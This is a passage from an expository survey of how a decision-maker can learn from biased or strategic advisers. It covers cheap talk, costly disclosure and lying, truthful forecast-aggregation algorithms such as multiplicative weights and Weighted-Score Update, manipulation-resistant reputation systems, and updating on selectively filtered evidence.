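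Each adviser can move the result only along a line at right angles to his own bias, and his favourite point on that line is also the minister's. Only the direction of the bias matters, not its size. The method fails if both biases lie along the same line, for example if the first adviser wants 10 million more for each budget and the second wants 20 million less for each. The minister can then trust both advisers about how to split the money between the budgets, but can't rely on either of them about the total.

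This equilibrium survives a small chance that an adviser has made a mistake, because each figure comes from only one adviser and the other cannot contradict it. Battaglini uses the result to explain a puzzle about the US Congress. Theories with a single quantity imply that a legislature should get its advice from committees that share its views, but Keith Krehbiel found in 1991 that a third of committees had a statistically significant ideological bias. If the direction of a committee's bias matters more than its size, such committees can still be informative. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) reports that a second adviser helped receivers in the laboratory extract more information about two-dimensional questions.

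The construction can still fail. Battaglini assumes that every combination of facts is possible. If budgets can't be negative, a report of 80 for flood defences contradicts a reported total of 60, and the minister must again decide whom to believe. Measurement error causes a different problem. Suppose an adviser wants more flood defences, and the minister asks him only about roads. If the two needs tend to rise together, and nobody has measured either exactly, a high figure for roads also raises her estimate for flood defences. He then has a reason to exaggerate the roads figure, even though he has no direct interest in roads.

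### Evidence that advisers can hide but not forge

Cheap talk models assume that nobody can check what advisers say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts them with models in which advisers can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Those models go back to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

In the simplest of these models, sellers gain nothing by hiding evidence. Suppose a seller has an inspection certificate with a grade from 1 to 10, each equally likely. If buyers took silence to mean an average grade of 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would show the certificate. Silence would then mean a grade from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The average grade of the silent sellers would fall to 2, then to 1.5, until only sellers with a 1 had nothing to gain from showing their certificates. Economists call this *unraveling*.

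Full unraveling requires that showing the certificate is free, and that buyers know the seller has one and wants to look good. If half of all sellers have no certificate, unraveling stops early. Sellers with grades from 1 to 4 don't show theirs, because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who have none, and a buyer who is shown no certificate expects a grade of about 4.6.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study how the presence of other advisers affects what an adviser discloses. In their model, the decision-maker wants to know whether a claim is true. Each adviser wants the decision-maker to assign the claim either as high or as low a probability as possible, and may or may not have evidence. The advisers' evidence is independent given whether the claim is true. If neither showing nor hiding evidence has a cost, each adviser discloses the same evidence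 as he would if he were alone, so every extra adviser helps the decision-maker.

Costs change this because an adviser who stays silent expects the other advisers' evidence to move the decision-maker, on average, from what she concludes from his silence towards what he himself believes. When showing evidence is costly, an adviser who is undecided about disclosing has better evidence than his silence suggests. He expects the others to correct her impression, so he keeps quiet. When hiding evidence is costly, an undecided adviser has worse evidence than his silence suggests. He expects the others to expose him, so he has little to gain from hiding it and discloses.

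Additional advisers therefore encourage disclosure when hiding information is costly, for example because of fines. (US regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for not reporting death and injury claims.) But additional advisers discourage disclosure when disclosing is costly, for example because it incurs legal fees or reveals trade secrets. In that case, even an extra adviser with the opposite bias can do harm.

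Kartik and colleagues prove this with an example. Each adviser has evidence with probability 80%. The evidence is conclusive 30% of the time. When it is inconclusive, it points the right way 70% of the time. An adviser's payoff is the probability the decision-maker assigns to his side, minus 0.36 if he shows evidence.

| | Gain from showing weak favourable evidence | Does he show it? | Decision-maker's expected squared error |
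|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 0.39 | Yes | 0.1864 |
| Two opposed advisers | 0.32 | No | 0.1900 |

A single adviser with weak favourable evidence can raise the decision-maker's probability from 0.31 to 0.70 by showing it. If an opponent also discloses all his favourable evidence, the first adviser can expect a probability of 0.38 by staying silent, so showing the evidence is no longer worth the cost. The same reasoning applies to the opponent, so in equilibrium both show only conclusive evidence. The decision-maker loses more in weak evidence than she gains in conclusive evidence.

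The harm is small and, oddly, the decision-maker can do better again if the cost rises to 0.38. A new equilibrium appears in which one adviser shows nothing, even if his evidence is conclusive. The other adviser then behaves as if he were alone, and the decision-maker's error falls back to 0.1864.

All this depends on the advisers' evidence being independent. If they hold the same piece of evidence or none, and disclosure is free, two opposed advisers each disclose less than they would alone. When an adviser who wants a high probability stays silent, one would usually suspect that he is hiding unfavorable evidence. But his opponent might have disclosed such evidence, so his silence is less suspicious when the opponent is silent too.

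### Advisers for whom lying is costly

In a common case between cheap talk and unforgeable evidence, advisers can lie but face a larger penalty for a bigger lie. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two opposed advisers who both know the facts and report to someone making a yes-or-no decision.

Suppose a regulator should approve a bridge only if its safety margin is positive. Approval is worth 10 to the builder, and overstating the margin by one unit lowers his payoff by 1. A rival firm wants the bridge rejected. If the regulator always expected the truth, a builder with a margin just below zero would report one just above it, because so small a lie would lower his payoff by much less than 10. Vaccari proves that somebody misreports in every equilibrium.

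The regulator may still learn the truth. Suppose the builder reports 10 whenever the real margin is between 0 and 10 and is otherwise honest, the rival is always honest, and the regulator approves only if the builder reports at least 10. To get approved, a builder with a negative margin would have to overstate it by more than 10, which costs more than approval is worth, so the regulator always decides correctly.

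This equilibrium requires an odd belief. Suppose the margin is 5, and both the builder and the rival report 5. For the equilibrium to hold, the regulator must reject the bridge, although two opponents agree that it is safe. She would have to believe that both had departed from their usual behaviour, and that the rival had overstated the margin against his own interest. A more natural belief is that only the builder departed from it, by telling the truth. But then she would approve the bridge, and the builder would have no reason to exaggerate. Vaccari proves that no equilibrium in which the decision-maker always chooses correctly survives if she must assume a single deviation whenever one would explain the reports, or if there is a small chance that she misreads them.

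In the equilibria that survive, both advisers are honest when the margin is far from zero. When it is closer to zero, each tells the truth with some probability and otherwise lies by an unpredictable amount. The regulator often learns the exact margin, but she sometimes makes the wrong decision.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) shows that whether the rival makes her better off depends on how sceptical she would be if the builder were her only source. If all margins in the relevant range are equally likely, and her gain or loss from approval is proportional to the margin, there is an equilibrium with the builder alone in which he reports 5 for every margin from −5 to 5 and she approves, mistakenly accepting every bridge with a margin between −5 and 0. In another equilibrium, she insists on a report of 10 and makes no mistakes, so no rival could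 improve her decisions.

Sanesi and Vaccari rule out the second equilibrium because it requires a sudden jump in the regulator's beliefs, where a report of 10 convinces her that the bridge is safe but a report of 9.9 convinces her that it isn't. Their criterion selects the first equilibrium, in which a rival helps if his position mirrors the builder's or if lying hurts him enough. An honest rival causes no mistakes of his own but still limits what the builder can get away with. The argument for competition is weaker if one thinks a regulator could sustain a strict standard by herself, as regulators sometimes do. Better information for the regulator also doesn't always raise total welfare, because the builder may gain more from a mistaken approval than she loses.

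### A mediator who must withstand groups of advisers

A website that turns expert reviews into a recommendation can commit to a rule, even if its users can't. *Resilient Information Aggregation* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) studies such a mediator. All the advisers know the facts and report to the mediator, which recommends one of two actions. The user follows the recommendation only if doing so is at least as good for her, on average, as always choosing the same action.

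With three or more advisers who act alone, the mediator can follow the majority. If the others are honest, no single adviser can change the result, so none has a reason to lie. The user can get the best action every time, even if no adviser shares her interests. The same is true if groups of up to $k$ advisers can collude, as long as $k$ is less than half the number of advisers.

When half or more of the advisers can collude, their preferences start to matter. Suppose a product is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and the user wants to buy it only if it is sound. The four advisers are the seller, who always wants a sale, a competitor, who never wants one, and two saboteurs, who want the user to choose wrongly. Any two of them can collude. Now suppose the competitor and one saboteur report that the product is faulty, while the seller and the other saboteur report that it is sound.

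- If the product is really faulty, the seller and his partner are lying, and both want a sale. To deter them, the mediator must not recommend buying more often than it does when all four report a fault.
- If the product is really sound, the competitor and his partner are lying, and both want to prevent a sale. To deter them, the mediator must recommend buying at least as often as it does when all four report that the product is sound.

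Together these conditions mean the mediator must recommend a faulty product at least as often as a sound one. The best it can do for the user is give the same advice in both cases, so she is right half the time instead of always.

Arieli and colleagues prove that this kind of ordering is the only constraint the advisers impose. It applies to a pair of states if the same reports could arise in both, with at most $k$ liars in each, all of whom would gain from moving the recommendation their way. The mediator must then recommend one action at least as often in the first state as in the second. With $m$ states there are at most about $m^2$ such conditions, however many groups could form, so a computer can quickly find the best rule for the user.

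One known ally among the advisers removes the constraint in the example, because she would never join a group that makes the user choose wrongly. But this assumes that advisers join a group only if they gain from its lie. Under a stricter standard that also covers advisers who act against their own interests, perhaps for a bribe, the seller and the competitor can make the recommendation worthless even if the other two advisers are on the user's side.

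## Learning whom to trust from track records

Someone who eventually learns the right answers can track how accurate each source has been. A traveller who checks several weather services every morning knows by evening whether it rained, and can rely more on the services that predicted accurately. This removes the main obstacle in the worst-case theorems, where the learner could not tell from the reports alone which half of the sources to believe.

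### Multiplicative weights

The standard method for scoring sources is *multiplicative weights*. Suppose there are $K$ sources and $T$ rounds, and each source has a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1 in every round.

1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the learner follows one source at random, with probability proportional to its weight. She can also use the weighted average of all the forecasts.
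3. After seeing the outcome, she multiplies each source's weight by $1-\eta\ell$. The *step size* $\eta$ determines how quickly she reacts to mistakes.

With a suitable step size, her regret against the best source is at most of the order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, whatever the sources report and whatever the outcomes are. The table shows her maximum average regret per round if the bound is $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$, which is proved below for a closely related method.

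| Sources | 1,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.235 | 0.024 |

Even if an attacker controlled 999 of 1,000 sources, the learner's average expected loss per round over 100,000 rounds would be at most 0.017 higher than that of the one honest source.

But matching the best source helps little if every source is bad. If all 1,000 copy a service that always forecasts 50%, the learner has no regret, but she could have done equally well with no sources.

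The method also gives every round the same weight. A source can be accurate for months and then lie on the one day that matters. The learner could give important days more weight, but the bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss in a single round, so if one day matters 100 times as much as the others, the bound is 100 times as large.

### Why sources exaggerate to gain weight

The guarantee compares the learner with the sources' reports, which may differ from their beliefs if they want influence. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which one source wants as much weight as possible in the next round. She believes an event has a probability of 50%, and all her rivals report 0%. Suppose there are ten rivals, everyone starts with equal weight, and $\eta = 0.5$. She expects 11.47% of the total weight in the next round if she reports 50%, and 11.56% if she reports 62%.

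If the event happens, each rival loses half its weight, so whatever weight she has left is a larger share of the total. This makes accuracy worth more to her if the event happens, so she shades her report towards it happening.

Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers had avoided this problem in 2017 by assuming that each source cares about its weight before the learner divides it by the total. Under that assumption, any proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal. Freeman and colleagues object that doubling every source's weight would leave each source's influence unchanged, so a source has no reason to care about its undivided weight.

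### Weighted-Score Update

Their own method, *Weighted-Score Update*, treats weight as money. The weights $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ start at $1/K$ each and always add up to 1. In every round, each source bets a share $\eta$ of its weight, where $\eta$ is at most one half. For each unit it bets, source $i$ gets back

$$1-\ell_i+\sum_j \pi_j\ell_j,$$

so it makes a profit if its loss is below the weighted average. The payouts add up to exactly what the sources bet. Adding the part of the weight that the source did not bet gives

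$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}=\pi_i\,(1-\eta L_i),\qquad L_i=\ell_i-\sum_j\pi_j\ell_j.$$

The update is the same as in multiplicative weights, except that it uses $L_i$, the source's loss relative to the average, instead of its loss $\ell_i$. The new weights add up to 1, so the learner doesn't need to divide by their total.

Suppose three sources have equal weights and report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the event happens, and $\eta = 0.5$. Their average loss is 0.327.

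| Report | Squared loss | Relative loss $L_i$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.317 | 0.386 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.167 | 0.361 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.483 | 0.253 |

The source that said 0.6 gains weight although it was not very accurate, because the average was worse.

To see why honesty is optimal, separate a source's own loss from the rest of the formula:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}=\pi_i-\eta\,\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,\ell_i+\eta\,\pi_i\sum_{j\ne i}\pi_j\ell_j.$$

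The last term depends on the outcome and on the rivals' reports, but the source cannot change it. Her own loss is multiplied by a number fixed before she reports, so she maximises her expected weight by minimising her expected loss. Under a proper scoring rule, that means reporting her belief. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, state more generally that an update is truthful if the new weight is a decreasing linear function of the source's loss. Multiplicative weights lacks this property because the learner divides by a total that depends on the source's report and the outcome.

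The regret bound follows from the fact that no weight can exceed 1. Let $L_t$ be the relative loss in round $t$ of the source that turns out best. Its weight starts at $1/K$, so

$$1\;\ge\;\frac1K\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta L_t).$$

Taking logarithms and using the inequality $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$, which holds for $x\le 1/2$, gives

$$0\;\ge\;-\ln K-\eta\sum_t L_t-\eta^2\sum_t L_t^2.$$

The learner's expected loss in each round is the weighted average of the sources' losses, so the sum of the $L_t$ is the best source's total loss minus hers, which is $-R$. Each $L_t^2$ is at most 1. Rearranging gives

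$$R\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta T,$$

and choosing $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$ makes this $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. In other words, a source that keeps beating the average keeps gaining weight, and before long it is most of the average.

Freeman and colleagues tested Weighted-Score Update on forecasts of American football games that visitors had submitted to FiveThirtyEight. In the 2018–19 season 15,702 people took part, but only 302 forecast all 267 games. The researchers repeatedly drew small groups from these 302 and had each method learn how much weight to give each forecaster. Weighted-Score Update did almost exactly as well as multiplicative weights, and the results were similar the following season.

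Both did worse than *Hedge*, a version that multiplies weights by $e^{-\eta\ell}$. Under squared loss, a learner who averages forecasts with Hedge can keep her regret to the order of $\ln K$ regardless of the number of rounds, and nobody had found a truthful method that could match this. Because all the methods received the same reports, the test measured how much performance is lost by using a truthful method, but not how much is gained if people report more honestly.

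In a separate simulation with 50 sources, every method that averaged the forecasts had negative regret, because averaging cancelled errors that even the best source made.

Sometimes the learner hears only from the source she picks, as when a television programme invites one forecaster each day. Freeman and colleagues' method for this case has regret of the order $T^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$. Zimmert and Marinov prove that no choice of its settings improves on $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case, but that a small correction to the estimated losses reduces the regret to $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 forecasters and 100,000 days, and ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 0.06 to about 0.01 per day. No method can do much better than $\sqrt{KT}$ even when all the forecasters are honest, so ensuring truthfulness adds little regret here.

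### Sources that look further ahead

All of these proofs assume that a source cares only about its weight in the next round. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), which studies learning how to pay sources when nobody ever sees the outcomes, makes the same assumption.

A source that looks two rounds ahead can gain by misreporting under Weighted-Score Update, though in the known example the gain is tiny. In that example, one source believes the round-one event is 70% likely and the round-two event 60% likely, while its rival reports 40% and then 0%. The first source expects to do much better than its rival in round two, and it gains most from that if their weights are still nearly equal. It therefore moves its round-one report towards its rival's to avoid a large change in the weights. With $\eta = 0.5$, its best report is about 69.4%, which increases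 its expected weight by about four millionths. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether larger gains are possible, and think the method is a good practical choice even for far-sighted sources.

Far-sightedness matters more when there is a single prize at the end. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how an ordinary winner-take-all contest rewards distorted forecasts. Suppose twenty economists all expect growth of about 2%, but actual growth is often a percentage point or more away from that. If everyone is honest, each wins about one time in twenty. If one reports slightly more than everybody else, she wins whenever growth turns out high, which is nearly half the time.

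Replacing the contest with a standard learning algorithm removes most of this incentive. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that such algorithms are already approximately truthful for far-sighted sources, and that they can pick a nearly best forecaster from $n$ candidates after a number of events proportional to $\log n$. Sadeghi and Fazel's summary of the result in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) is that, with $K$ sources and $T$ rounds, regret stays on the order of $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ and no sensible source reports a figure further than about $1/\sqrt T$ from its belief. Over 10,000 rounds, this limits misreporting to roughly one percentage point, ignoring constants.

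Small steps keep the reports close to honest. In the earlier example with ten rivals, the source's best report was 62% with $\eta = 0.5$, but would be only 50.2% with $\eta = 0.01$.

Sadeghi and Fazel extend this to a learner who selects several sources at once, as a tournament does when it rewards its top eight forecasters. A hundred forecasters can form 186 billion groups of eight, too many in practice to treat each group as one source. Instead, the learner can add random noise to each forecaster's total loss and pick the eight with the lowest results. This method is approximately truthful if the noise has a Laplace distribution, which makes large values relatively common, but not if the noise is normally distributed.

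*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) was the first paper to combine vanishing regret with exact truthfulness for far-sighted sources. Its mechanism, FPL-ELF, uses a lottery that no source wants to win.

1. For every past event, she picks one source at random.
2. She gives that source a penalty point with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, where $\ell$ is its loss on that event. A perfect forecast has a 50% chance of a point, and the worst possible forecast has a 75% chance.
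3. She follows the source with the fewest points, and breaks ties at random.

In the next round she discards all the points and redraws the lotteries for the old events, so a source never knows its exact standing.

A source's report on an event matters only if the learner picks that source for the event. No other source can then get a point for that event, so avoiding the point is worth the same however good the rivals' forecasts were. The source no longer has a reason to skew its report towards outcomes that hurt its rivals, and it does best by minimising its expected loss on each event, whichever future round it cares about.

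The method learns slowly because each event tests only one source. Komiyama and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of the order $\sqrt{TK}\,\log T$ when there are at least as many rounds as sources. With 100 sources and 10,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, this bound is 0.92 per round, compared with 0.02 for multiplicative weights. With a million rounds, it falls to 0.14. They believe that a better proof would remove the $\log T$, but suspect, without a proof, that no exactly truthful method can avoid the $\sqrt{TK}$. Running a separate lottery for every source on every event would speed up learning, but they show that the method would no longer be truthful.

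Their proof also requires *belief independence*, meaning that each source thinks the outcome and the other reports in one round are independent of those in every other round. Suppose a source thinks rain is 50% likely, and her only rival forecasts 90%. She also thinks the rival is either excellent or hopeless, and that today will show which. If he is excellent, she cannot overtake him, so her report matters only if he is hopeless. In that case it will probably stay dry, so she should forecast less than 50%. Belief independence rules out this reasoning, which makes it an awkward assumption, because people usually keep track records in the belief that past accuracy predicts future accuracy.

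Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant competition that has used either the approximately truthful mechanism or ELF, the exactly truthful lottery on which FPL-ELF builds. ELF needs a number of events proportional to $n\log n$ to find a good forecaster among $n$. Both mechanisms also choose the winner partly by chance, which organisers dislike. As an alternative, Srinivasan and colleagues propose scoring forecasters against a combination of their most accurate peers' forecasts instead of the outcomes. This is less noisy and involves no lottery, but they have no proof that it makes honesty optimal.

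### Influence that raters must earn

Multiplicative weights is a poor choice for a website where anyone can open an account. Every account starts with the same weight, so an attacker who opens a million of them has nearly all the influence until those accounts lose weight for wrong predictions.

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the Influence Limiter, which gives newcomers almost no influence and lets them earn more. The limiter works on top of an ordinary recommender system that predicts whether a particular user, the target, will like an item.

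1. Each rater has an account with a small starting balance of $c/n$, where $n$ is the number of false identities the system must withstand and $c$ is the total damage its operator is willing to accept.
2. When a rater rates an item, the recommender works out how far this rating would normally move the prediction for the target.
3. The limiter allows only part of that move, so that even if the rating is completely wrong, it cannot add more to the prediction error than the rater's balance.
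4. If the target later rates the item herself, the limiter adds to the rater's balance any reduction in error that the rating caused, and subtracts any increase.

For example, suppose errors are squared, the starting balance is 0.01, and the prediction for each item starts at 50%. A new rater who knows the target's taste rates a series of items, and the target likes all of them. Each rating would normally raise the prediction for that item to 80%.

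| Item | Prediction the limiter allows | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 54% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 57% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 71% | 0.41 |
| 7 | 80% | 0.62 |

At first the balance roughly doubles with each good rating. The rater has full influence by the seventh item.

An attacker can also earn a balance and then use it to give false ratings, but the harm he does can't exceed the good he has already done plus the starting balance of $c/n$. With $n$ identities, his net damage over all items is therefore at most $c$. Resnick and Sami call such a system *$(n,c)$-robust*. The guarantee needs no assumption about how many raters are honest, because the target's own ratings serve as the ground truth. Raters who only want more influence also have a reason to rate honestly.

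Resnick and Sami are too optimistic when they argue that attackers have no reason to attack once the damage is limited. An attacker may care about only one item. He can accurately rate a hundred films that don't matter to him, then use all the influence he gains on the one he was paid to promote. He achieves his goal even though his net damage is small.

The limiter also discards information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss is at most of the order $\log(n/c)$ for each honest rater, summed over all the items he rates. The bound is logarithmic because a rater's balance can double with each good rating, as in the table. If the system had to withstand a thousand times as many identities, the starting balance would be a thousand times smaller, and the rater would need about ten more good ratings to reach full influence.

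They also prove that every $(n,c)$-robust system must, in the worst case, discard information of this order from each honest rater. In the proof, an attacker has $n$ identities that all guess at random. If each item is equally likely to be good or bad, about $n/2^k$ of them will have a perfect record after $k$ items by luck alone. That number falls to $c$ only after about $\log_2(n/c)$ items. Until then, the system can't give much influence to people with perfect records without also giving it to too many lucky guessers. With a million false identities, about one should still have a perfect record after 20 items.

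If an attacker can create unlimited identities, no track record is long enough to show that a rater can be trusted. A system that is robust against the attacker must also ignore all honest raters, which makes it useless. A system open to everyone therefore has to make new identities hard to create or limit their number, because no scoring method can make up for identities that anyone can create freely.

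The guarantee also covers only immediate damage, the change in a prediction directly after a rating. Recommender systems use old ratings to interpret new ones, so an attacker might rate two unrelated films in a way that makes the system treat them as similar. When an honest rater later praises one of them, the system wrongly recommends the other, and the limiter lowers the honest rater's reputation for the mistake. Resnick and Sami note that traders in prediction markets can attempt something similar, but that the attack is easier in recommender systems because the attacker can often predict exactly how the system will respond. They leave this problem open.

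*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) studies a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the damage that each malicious or incompetent member can do. In the worst case, this damage grows more slowly than the number of dealings and does not depend on the size of the community. The guarantee holds for every group of honest members at once, even if different groups want incompatible things. But the limit applies to each malicious member separately, so it does not by itself stop someone who can keep creating new ones.

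### Limited corruption in otherwise random data

Most track records fall between fully honest and fully controlled by an attacker. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) considers one such case. The sources' losses are random, and the best source's average loss per round is at least $\Delta$ lower than any other source's. An adversary then changes some of the losses. The total size of these changes over all rounds is the *corruption budget* $C$.

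If the learner knows $\Delta$ and sets $\eta=\Delta/2$, the regret of multiplicative weights is at most of the order

$$\frac{\ln K}{\Delta}+C.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of rounds. With 10 sources and $\Delta = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, it is about 23 without corruption, whether the learner continues for a thousand rounds or a million. If the adversary completely falsifies 50 rounds, the bound rises to about 73. Each unit of corruption adds about one unit of regret, and the damage does not spread to later rounds.

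In practice the learner knows neither $\Delta$ nor $C$. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* shows that she can do as well without them by using a version of the method that adjusts the step size as it goes.

*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (2020) studies a forecaster with two sources, one of them malicious. It finds that the classical multiplicative weights algorithm cannot resist the attack, while an adaptive version is asymptotically optimal, so in the long run the forecaster could not do substantially better. This is consistent with the general regret bound, which holds only if the step size $\eta$ suits the number of rounds $T$. If $\eta$ stays fixed, the term $\eta T$ in that bound keeps growing.

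Zimmert and Marinov show that a learner can also adapt in this way while keeping sources truthful, provided the sources look only one round ahead. Even if she hears from just one source per round, her regret grows only logarithmically in $T$ when losses are random and one source is clearly best, and stays of order $\sqrt{KT}$ otherwise.

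## Updating on evidence that someone has selected or ordered

A source that has never said anything false can still mislead people by choosing which true things to show them. *Filtered evidence* is true evidence that someone has selected in this way.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time, and a source shows three flips, all heads. If the source picked those three flips before tossing the coin, the odds of bias rise by a factor of $(0.75/0.5)^3\approx 3.4$. But the source may have tossed the coin ten times, intending to show three heads if it got them. The chance of at least three heads in ten tosses is 99.96% with the biased coin and 94.5% with the fair one, so the odds of bias then rise by a factor of only 1.06.

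| How the source chose what to show | Odds of bias multiplied by | Chance of bias, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Three flips picked in advance | 3.4 | 77% |
| Three heads out of ten flips, whenever possible | 1.06 | 51% |
| Every head out of ten flips, and no tails | 0.026 | 3% |

In the last row, the listener can work out that the other seven flips were tails.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, sets a similar puzzle and answers that the probability of bias could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. The remedy is to update on *being shown* the evidence $E$, and not just on $E$ itself:

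$$\frac{P(\text{biased}\mid \text{shown }E)}{P(\text{fair}\mid \text{shown }E)}=\frac{P(\text{biased})}{P(\text{fair})}\times\frac{P(\text{shown }E\mid\text{biased})}{P(\text{shown }E\mid\text{fair})}.$$

This also means that a source's silence is evidence. If a source that would show three heads whenever it could shows nothing, it had at most two heads, and the odds of bias fall by a factor of about 130.

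A listener who isn't sure of the source's rule should average over the possible rules. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the source selected its three heads from ten flips, she should multiply the odds by 2.3 instead of 3.4. At 50%, the factor is only 1.3. Mild suspicion has such a large effect because a selective source nearly always has three heads to show, while an impartial one has them much less often.

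A listener who knows the rule a source uses to select evidence can correct for it. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, points out that the danger comes from being mistaken about that rule. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will land tails about 100 times in 10,000 tosses. If the listener wrongly believes a source is impartial, it could show her only those 100 tosses and convince her that the coin nearly always lands tails. Davis therefore prefers blatant cherry-picking to the subtle kind.

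A second source with the opposite aim can help a great deal. Suppose it sees the same ten flips and shows three tails whenever it can. If the first source shows three heads and the second shows three tails, there were between three and seven heads, and the odds of bias roughly halve. If only the first shows its three, there were at least eight heads, and the odds rise almost tenfold. Yudkowsky describes this as the theory behind trials, where one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence. He thinks it works less well for questions with more than two sides.

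Extra sources don't help if they all filter facts in the same way. Davis imagines a town where people risk punishment if they mention more than one fact that favours the Blue party for every three that favour the Greens. Of nine relevant facts, three favour each party and three are neutral. All nine can still come up, because different people mention different Blue facts, but each Blue fact comes up only a third as often as the others. No single speaker looks like a liar, and hearing more speakers repeats the distortion. A listener who knew about the rule could count each Blue mention three times to correct for it.

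Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. People who already know the best arguments for their own side have no reason to think an opponent is hiding better ones, so they should give the opponent's facts full weight.

### When the fact alone is enough

*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) states the exact condition under which a listener can ignore how evidence reached her. Updating on a fact gives the same answer as updating on being told it if, and only if, the chance of being told is the same in every possible world where the fact is true. Statisticians call this *coarsening at random*. The source that picks three flips in advance meets the condition. The selective source fails it because it has to show a particular three flips if those are the only heads, but can choose among 120 sets of three if all ten flips are heads.

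The Monty Hall puzzle shows how much the way evidence is selected can matter. A prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. The contestant must then decide whether to switch to door 3. Yudkowsky considers three kinds of host.

- If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching wins two times in three. He is certain to open door 2 when the prize is behind door 3, but does so only half the time when it is behind door 1 (assuming he then chooses at random).
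- If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching wins half the time. He was equally likely to open it in both remaining cases, so the condition holds.
- If he opens a door only when the contestant has picked the prize, switching always loses.

Grünwald and Halpern also discuss a prisoner who knows that two of three prisoners will be executed. He asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. If he updates only on the fact that the named prisoner will die, the probability he assigns to his own execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. This must be a mistake, because if either answer would lower the probability, he could have lowered it without asking.

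They find that the condition does not often hold. It always holds if the possible messages never overlap, as when someone reports only the decade of their birth. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) studies what to do when messages overlap and the source's rule for choosing between them is unknown. In its example, someone rolls a fair die and says truthfully either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6". After a 3 or a 4, the speaker can choose either message. If a listener hears "1, 2, 3 or 4" and updates only on the fact that the roll was one of those numbers, each gets a probability of 1/4. But if the speaker chooses by tossing a coin, the probability of a 3 is 1/6.

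Van Ommen and colleagues treat the listener as playing against a speaker who wants her forecast to be as bad as possible. They don't think real speakers are usually so hostile, but the approach gives a guarantee that holds for every rule the speaker might follow. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true number, the safest forecast is 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4 after one message, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4 and 1/3 each for 5 and 6 after the other. The expected loss is then 1.33 whatever the speaker's rule, compared with 1.39 for the obvious forecast of 1/4 each. In other cases, the safest forecast can depend on which loss function the listener uses.

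### The difficulty of modelling the source

With a die, the listener can easily list everything the speaker might have said. Grünwald and Halpern give an example where this is much harder. A soldier, Judy Benjamin, is lost in a region divided into Red and Blue territory. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular half of it, and then the radio fails. To work out whether being told this makes Red territory more or less likely, she would need to know what else headquarters might have said and how likely each message was in each part of the region. She is unlikely to have thought about this before the call.

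Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of rational belief, argued in 2020 that this reasoning is very hard even in principle. To know why someone said a thing, one might have to know everything they will ever say. A simple version of the argument supposes that a listener

- trusts the speaker completely, and so gives probability zero to any rule that would make him contradict himself at some point,
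- is open-minded, and so gives some positive probability to every other rule that a computer program could follow, and
- can calculate these probabilities as precisely as she likes.

Someone could then use her beliefs to find out whether any given program will ever contradict itself. He would run the program while calculating her probability for it more and more precisely, until either the program contradicted itself or the probability was clearly above zero. One of these must eventually happen, so this method would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 no program can solve. So no listener whose beliefs a computer could calculate can have all three properties.

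The listener can still consider a short list of plausible rules, as in the coin example. The listener can also give some probability to speakers who will contradict themselves later, and rule those speakers out when they do. The problem does not arise in the equilibrium models of sellers who hide bad certificates, because the buyer in those models already knows what the seller wants.

### When order does no harm

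Someone who can't choose which facts come out may still be able to choose their order. For an ideal Bayesian with a fixed model, this makes no difference to the final belief. After learning $E_1,\dots,E_n$, her probability for a hypothesis $H$ is

$$P(H\mid E_1,\dots,E_n)=\frac{P(H, E_1,\dots,E_n)}{P(E_1,\dots,E_n)},$$

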